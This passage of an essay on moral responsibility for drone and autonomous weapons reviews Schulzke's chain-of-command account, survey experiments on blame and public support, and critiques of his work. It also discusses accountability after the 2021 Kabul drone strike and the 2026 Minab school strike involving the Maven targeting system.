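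Oimann compares this proposal with Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's "moral gambit", in which people use the weapon hoping that nothing will go wrong, and agree beforehand to take responsibility if something does. Taddeo and Blanchard, who discuss Schulzke, would forbid the gambit for lethal weapons because it would risk other people's lives. Oimann regards both proposals as practical ways to deal with harm whether or not anyone is culpable. They may settle who pays, but Oimann doubts that they would satisfy the victims' resentment, because people want to punish someone who deserves it.

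### Whom people actually blame

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how people assign responsibility in a case based on Sparrow's surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers of the survey language. The final sample included 103 people in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

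Participants read that a General Smith had sent an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and that its pilot had bombed a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the pilot was either an experienced human or an artificial intelligence "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They then rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

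People thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions, but they held the general more responsible when the pilot was a machine. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany, a moderate effect. American and German participants clearly held the general responsible for the machine's crime, with average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, but not for the human pilot's. Japanese participants held the general responsible in both versions.

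Participants blamed the machine as well as the general who sent it. They held the machine less responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was still above the midpoint overall. Most philosophers, by contrast, think it makes no sense to blame a machine. Participants also held the general who sent the machine less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb. The average rating for general and pilot together did not differ significantly between the version with a human pilot and the version with a machine.

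The results fit Schulzke's claim that responsibility moves up the chain of command, except that he gives none of it to the machine. They also fit an argument by the philosopher John Danaher, which Kneer and Christen set out to test. Danaher thinks people have a strong urge to punish someone for a serious harm, and may target an innocent person if nobody deserves punishment. Kneer and Christen did not ask participants whether the general had been careless, so we cannot tell whether participants thought the general had done something wrong or simply wanted someone to blame.

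## Schulzke on drones, and how armed forces act in practice

Kneer and Christen's participants were willing to blame a general for what a machine pilot did. Whether a real general would face any consequences depends on an armed force's rules and whether anyone enforces them. Schulzke examines such rules in *The Morality of Drone Warfare and the Politics of Regulation*. Much of the book concerns remotely piloted drones, such as the American Predator and Reaper, though he also considers types still in development. He argues that drones are morally justifiable and that, with good regulation, they could help armed forces follow just war theory and international law more closely.

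### What drones make possible

Schulzke thinks most weapons are morally neutral and should be judged by what people do with them. The exceptions are a few weapons, mainly weapons of mass destruction, that he thinks nobody could ever use morally. In *A Good Guy with a Drone*, a review of the book, Archambault (2020) explains that Schulzke relies on the idea of a weapon's "latent potential", meaning the range of good and bad uses open to the people who have it. If a drone crew kills civilians through negligence, or even on purpose, Schulzke blames the crew and not drones.

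He also thinks that drones can be used with more restraint than comparable weapons. Suppose soldiers on patrol see a man on a roof holding what might be a rifle. If they wait to find out, he may shoot them, so their orders will probably let them fire before they are sure. A drone operator in another country is in no danger from the man, so he can keep watching while the aircraft circles, and it matters less if the man turns out to be a fighter and gets away. An army could therefore give drone crews much stricter rules of engagement than it gives infantry, and tolerate little or no risk to civilians.

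In the chapter *The Moral Landscape of Drone Warfare* (2016), Schulzke answers critics who blame drones for targeted killings, unreliability and arms races. He finds some of these concerns plausible but thinks the critics take them too far. He considers drones only "one symptom" of an American strategy of fighting terrorism by any means available. The United States could also kill suspected terrorists with commando raids, bombers or cruise missiles, so giving up drones would not end the policy.

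### The rules he proposes

The potential for restraint matters little unless someone requires crews to use it, and Schulzke devotes two chapters to regulation. In one, on decisions to go to war, Schulzke discusses public opinion as a way to hold leaders accountable and calls for more transparency, without which the public would have little to judge.

The other chapter concerns conduct in war. Its proposals include:

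- **Keeping civilian and military roles separate.** This matters because the Central Intelligence Agency, a civilian body, has flown armed drones as well as the air force.
- **Clarifying chains of command.** Responsibility can pass up the ranks only if everyone knows whose orders a crew is following.
- **"Video policing".** Drones film what they attack, so investigators could check a crew's account against the recording.
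- **An ethic of rules.** Schulzke discusses this alongside military virtue ethics, the view that good conduct in war comes from soldiers' good character.

Schulzke devotes a chapter to autonomous drones. He asks whether they are inevitable and whether they could be inherently immoral, then turns to malfunctions and the problem of assigning responsibility. He ends with "absolute rules of engagement", which would presumably allow no exceptions in the field. Such rules suit a machine in one respect, since it has no life to protect and so no excuse for breaking them. They would also make blame easier to assign, because investigators could identify an officer's decision to loosen one.

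An earlier article suggests what a rule of this kind might require. In *Robots as weapons in just wars*, Schulzke (2011) argued that robots make mistakes but avoid most of the impairments that cloud soldiers' judgement in battle. He thought armies could use them consistently with just war theory if they programmed them to fire only on the most clearly hostile targets. But he warned against using robots in counterinsurgency, because they might alienate the local population and escalate the fighting. This risk comes from how people react to the weapon, so it would remain even if the robots never hit the wrong person.

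### Does cheaper war mean more war?

Critics of drones often argue that leaders will fight more readily when none of their own soldiers can die. Walsh and Schulzke (2015) tested part of this argument in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, published by the US Army War College. In January 2015 they recruited 3,784 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid each 40 cents.

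Each participant read a mock news story about an American plan to use force in Yemen. The story described a drone strike, an air strike by piloted aircraft or an attack by ground troops. It also gave one of four aims:

- attacking militants who had previously attacked the United States;
- punishing a foreign state for threatening oil shipments from the Persian Gulf;
- stopping mass killings; or
- preventing the violent overthrow of a foreign government.

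This made 12 versions, and Walsh and Schulzke randomly assigned about 300 people to each. The drone stories said no American personnel would be at risk. The air strike stories said the targets probably had no weapons that could threaten aircraft, and the ground troop stories did not mention risk. Participants then estimated how many American troops would die or be wounded, and rated the plan on a four-point scale from strong disapproval to strong approval.

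Respondents expected the fewest casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They also supported drone strikes more than ground attacks for all four aims, and more than piloted air strikes for every aim except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. Average support stayed between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove" whichever weapon the story described. Replacing ground troops with drones changed support by about as much as the gap between men and women, and by no more than the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

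Walsh and Schulzke concluded that critics were right to raise the danger but had exaggerated it. Drones might tip a closely divided public towards war but would probably not make an unpopular war popular. They expected drones with more autonomy to have a similar effect, because remote pilots are already out of danger and removing them would save no more American lives. In their later book of survey experiments, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, they again found effects on public support that were "important but nuanced".

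Even the small effect may partly reflect what participants inferred from the choice of weapon. They might have assumed, for example, that a government sends drones where ground troops would be in unusual danger. Other researchers later ran three versions of the experiment in which they led participants to believe that the weather had determined whether the attack used drones or ground troops. Support did not differ between the two.

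Schulzke is less generous to the critics in his book than in the study. According to Archambault, he rejects outright the idea that drones might encourage the use of force, and says that stronger norms against aggression and more transparency could deal with any valid worry. The experiment does not support such a firm rejection, because it measured what members of the public would approve, whereas the critics mainly worry about presidents and ministers. Walsh and Schulzke say that drones are likely to attract politicians who care about approval ratings, and that leaders can often go to war without much regard for public opinion. This freedom also weakens public opinion as a check on leaders, one of the forms of accountability Schulzke considers in the book.

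### Archambault's objection

Archambault welcomes the idea of latent potential and thinks it might help compare remotely flown weapons with autonomous ones. But he complains that the book contains very little about how armed forces have used drones. Without such evidence, he argues, the moral advantages Schulzke claims for drones "remain little more than hypothetical".

He cites research by Megan Braun and Daniel Brunstetter, who found that a high proportion of targeted killing strikes killed civilians, and that this happened more often than with other weapons. He also cites the geographer Derek Gregory, who argues that operators can see a scene in sharp detail without understanding it. An operator may watch a group of men for hours and still mistake a village meeting for a gathering of fighters. Operators also use drones to watch over friendly troops on the ground, and may then be quick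 to see threats to them, so they can feel pressure to fire even when they are safe themselves.

Archambault also thinks that Schulzke starts his moral assessment too late. A government that sends drones has already chosen to protect its own troops instead of putting them on the ground, where they might have protected civilians. Schulzke claims that drones make attacks more proportionate but sets aside whether the attacks achieve anything. Proportionality weighs harm against military gain, so if killing a militant commander makes nobody safer, even a few civilian deaths may be disproportionate.

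Schulzke counts the possible good uses of drones in their favour but does not count bad uses against them. If weapons are neutral, it is hard to see why restraint that operators have yet to show should count in favour of drones.

Schulzke's best reply is that he is comparing what different weapons allow. A drone crew that kills carelessly could have waited, while an infantry patrol in the same place might have had no safe way to wait. The crew's failure is therefore a reason to write stricter rules and punish people who break them. He could add that we cannot infer from the civilian death toll of targeted killing what commandos or bombers would have done on the same missions. Braun and Brunstetter's comparison with other weapons is relevant, but a policy of killing people in their homes and cars will endanger families whatever weapon a government uses.

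This reply works as a defence of drones in principle, but it makes the practical case for them depend on governments adopting and enforcing the rules. Schulzke's argument about the chain of command likewise shows that people *can* be responsible for an autonomous weapon's acts, but not that an armed force will hold them responsible.

### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to stop an attack by the Islamic State, but in September it admitted that the strike had been a tragic mistake. A high-level investigation found no violation of law, but left commanders to decide whether anyone should face a reprimand or demotion. Two senior generals found no grounds for penalising anybody,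 and in December the Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, accepted their recommendation.

A critic of Taddeo and Blanchard has used this case to question their "moral gambit" of accepting responsibility beforehand. If an officer accepts responsibility in this way and the weapon does serious harm, the officer ought to face consequences. The critic doubts that this would happen, since the Pentagon punished nobody over ten widely reported deaths. Mistakes by the non-lethal weapons that Taddeo and Blanchard have in mind would probably attract less attention.

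The leniency has structural causes. Amnesty International reported in 2014 that American military justice depended heavily on troops' own accounts of their actions, and that commanders decided whether a case went to trial. Commanders have little reason to press for investigations that may expose their own mistakes. Outsiders cannot easily make up for this, because much of the evidence is secret and few reporters cover the Pentagon full time.

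The critic does not discuss Schulzke, but a similar worry seems to apply to his account. He expects responsibility to pass up the military hierarchy to superiors, but those superiors may control the process that is supposed to judge them. His moral claim could still be true, because a commander can deserve blame without receiving it. The lack of punishment in the Kabul case also does not prove that anyone deserved it. But people flew that drone and chose its target, so autonomy cannot explain why nobody was punished.

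The critic also describes the opposite danger, that real accountability might make officers too cautious. The critic compares them to the US Food and Drug Administration, which gets blamed if it approves a dangerous drug but rarely if people die while waiting for a good one. In the early 1980s, a team at the agency was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Their supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. An officer might likewise decide not to use an autonomous weapon that would have saved civilians, because nobody would blame the officer for waiting.

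Soldiers are probably more used to taking risks than drug regulators are, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, after the massacre of about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995, the United Nations allowed most of its peacekeepers to use lethal force to protect civilians, but they have hardly ever done so. The lawyers Cedric Ryngaert and Nico Schrijver list several reasons, including that peacekeepers fear penalties for acting more than for failing to act.

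Distributed responsibility could ease or worsen this problem. A commander who knows that the engineers will answer for their own mistakes may be less afraid to act. But Schulzke's approach also gives many people a reason to refuse approval, and any of them might be able to delay a weapon that the others rightly consider safe. An armed force could reduce this danger by also holding people accountable for harm they allowed by doing nothing. Schulzke's principle permits this because it covers failures to act as well as actions.

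### Gaps that institutions choose

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from a US military studies centre, Filler argues that artificial intelligence creates no accountability gap by itself, and that any gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Filler does not discuss Schulzke but divides responsibility in much the same way. Developers answer for design limits they could foresee, operators for their judgement on the spot, commanders for authorising the weapon, and states for the laws that govern it.

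Filler calls the main danger a "moral car wash". Software sorts the data, scores a target and records that someone completed each check, so the person who approves the strike can feel that the system made the decision. Each contributor sees only a technical task. The division of labour on which Schulzke bases shared responsibility can therefore also help people avoid feeling responsible.

Filler recommends good records but separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. Even a perfect log of a bad strike is useful only if someone with authority reads it and acts. Filler would also require commanders to learn the conditions under which a system fails before they may use it, and would build delays and limits into the process, such as testing, legal review and restrictions on where the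 system may operate.

The hard case for Schulzke was a weapon that does something terrible even though everyone involved behaved well. Filler answers that commanders are wrong to use a system in any setting where they cannot reliably understand it. This closes much of the responsibility gap, but it would forbid many of the learning machines that worried Sparrow, so Filler concedes much of Sparrow's practical conclusion. It also does not settle cases where a commander had good reason to think the system was well understood but was mistaken.

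Institutional choice plausibly explains what happened after Kabul, but it is less reassuring as a defence of autonomous weapons. If armed forces regularly choose not to hold anyone responsible, a critic can object to giving them such weapons without showing that the responsibility gap is unavoidable.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that more than 170 people died, most of them pupils. According to Klare, senior US officials said the Pentagon had relied in the campaign on the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence data, to identify important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven supports human decisions and does not launch attacks, so an autonomous weapon did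 not carry out the strike. But the case tests whether a chain of command will account for a mistake when software has helped choose the targets.

Accounts differ on how far the software was to blame. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officials told the paper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that an ordinary human mistake was more likely. In September, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly attributed the error partly to outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. Even reliance on Maven concerns how people used the software as much as the software itself.

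The accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest, because a program can work as its makers intended and still pass on an old mistake. In *Explained| How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) reports that nobody had adequately updated the military's record of the site after it changed, and the error then passed through the targeting process. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems used in the war had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

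On Schulzke's approach, an inquiry would look at whoever should have updated the record, whoever cut the staff, and whoever set a pace that left little time for checking. It would also ask what Maven's developers had told the military about old data. The law of war requires all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence already showed a failure to take them, which would be a fairly ordinary human failing.

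The inquiry has moved slowly. An officer from outside Central Command, which commands US forces in the Middle East, led an independent review. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July KEYT, a Californian television station, reported that, according to members of Congress, the officer had submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held on to it since.

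By early July the administration had not directly accepted blame, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings later that month, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, though it had been almost finished for months.

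The Pentagon had still not released the findings by late November. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how much blame belongs to the people who kept the records, the commanders who relied on them or the company that built the software.
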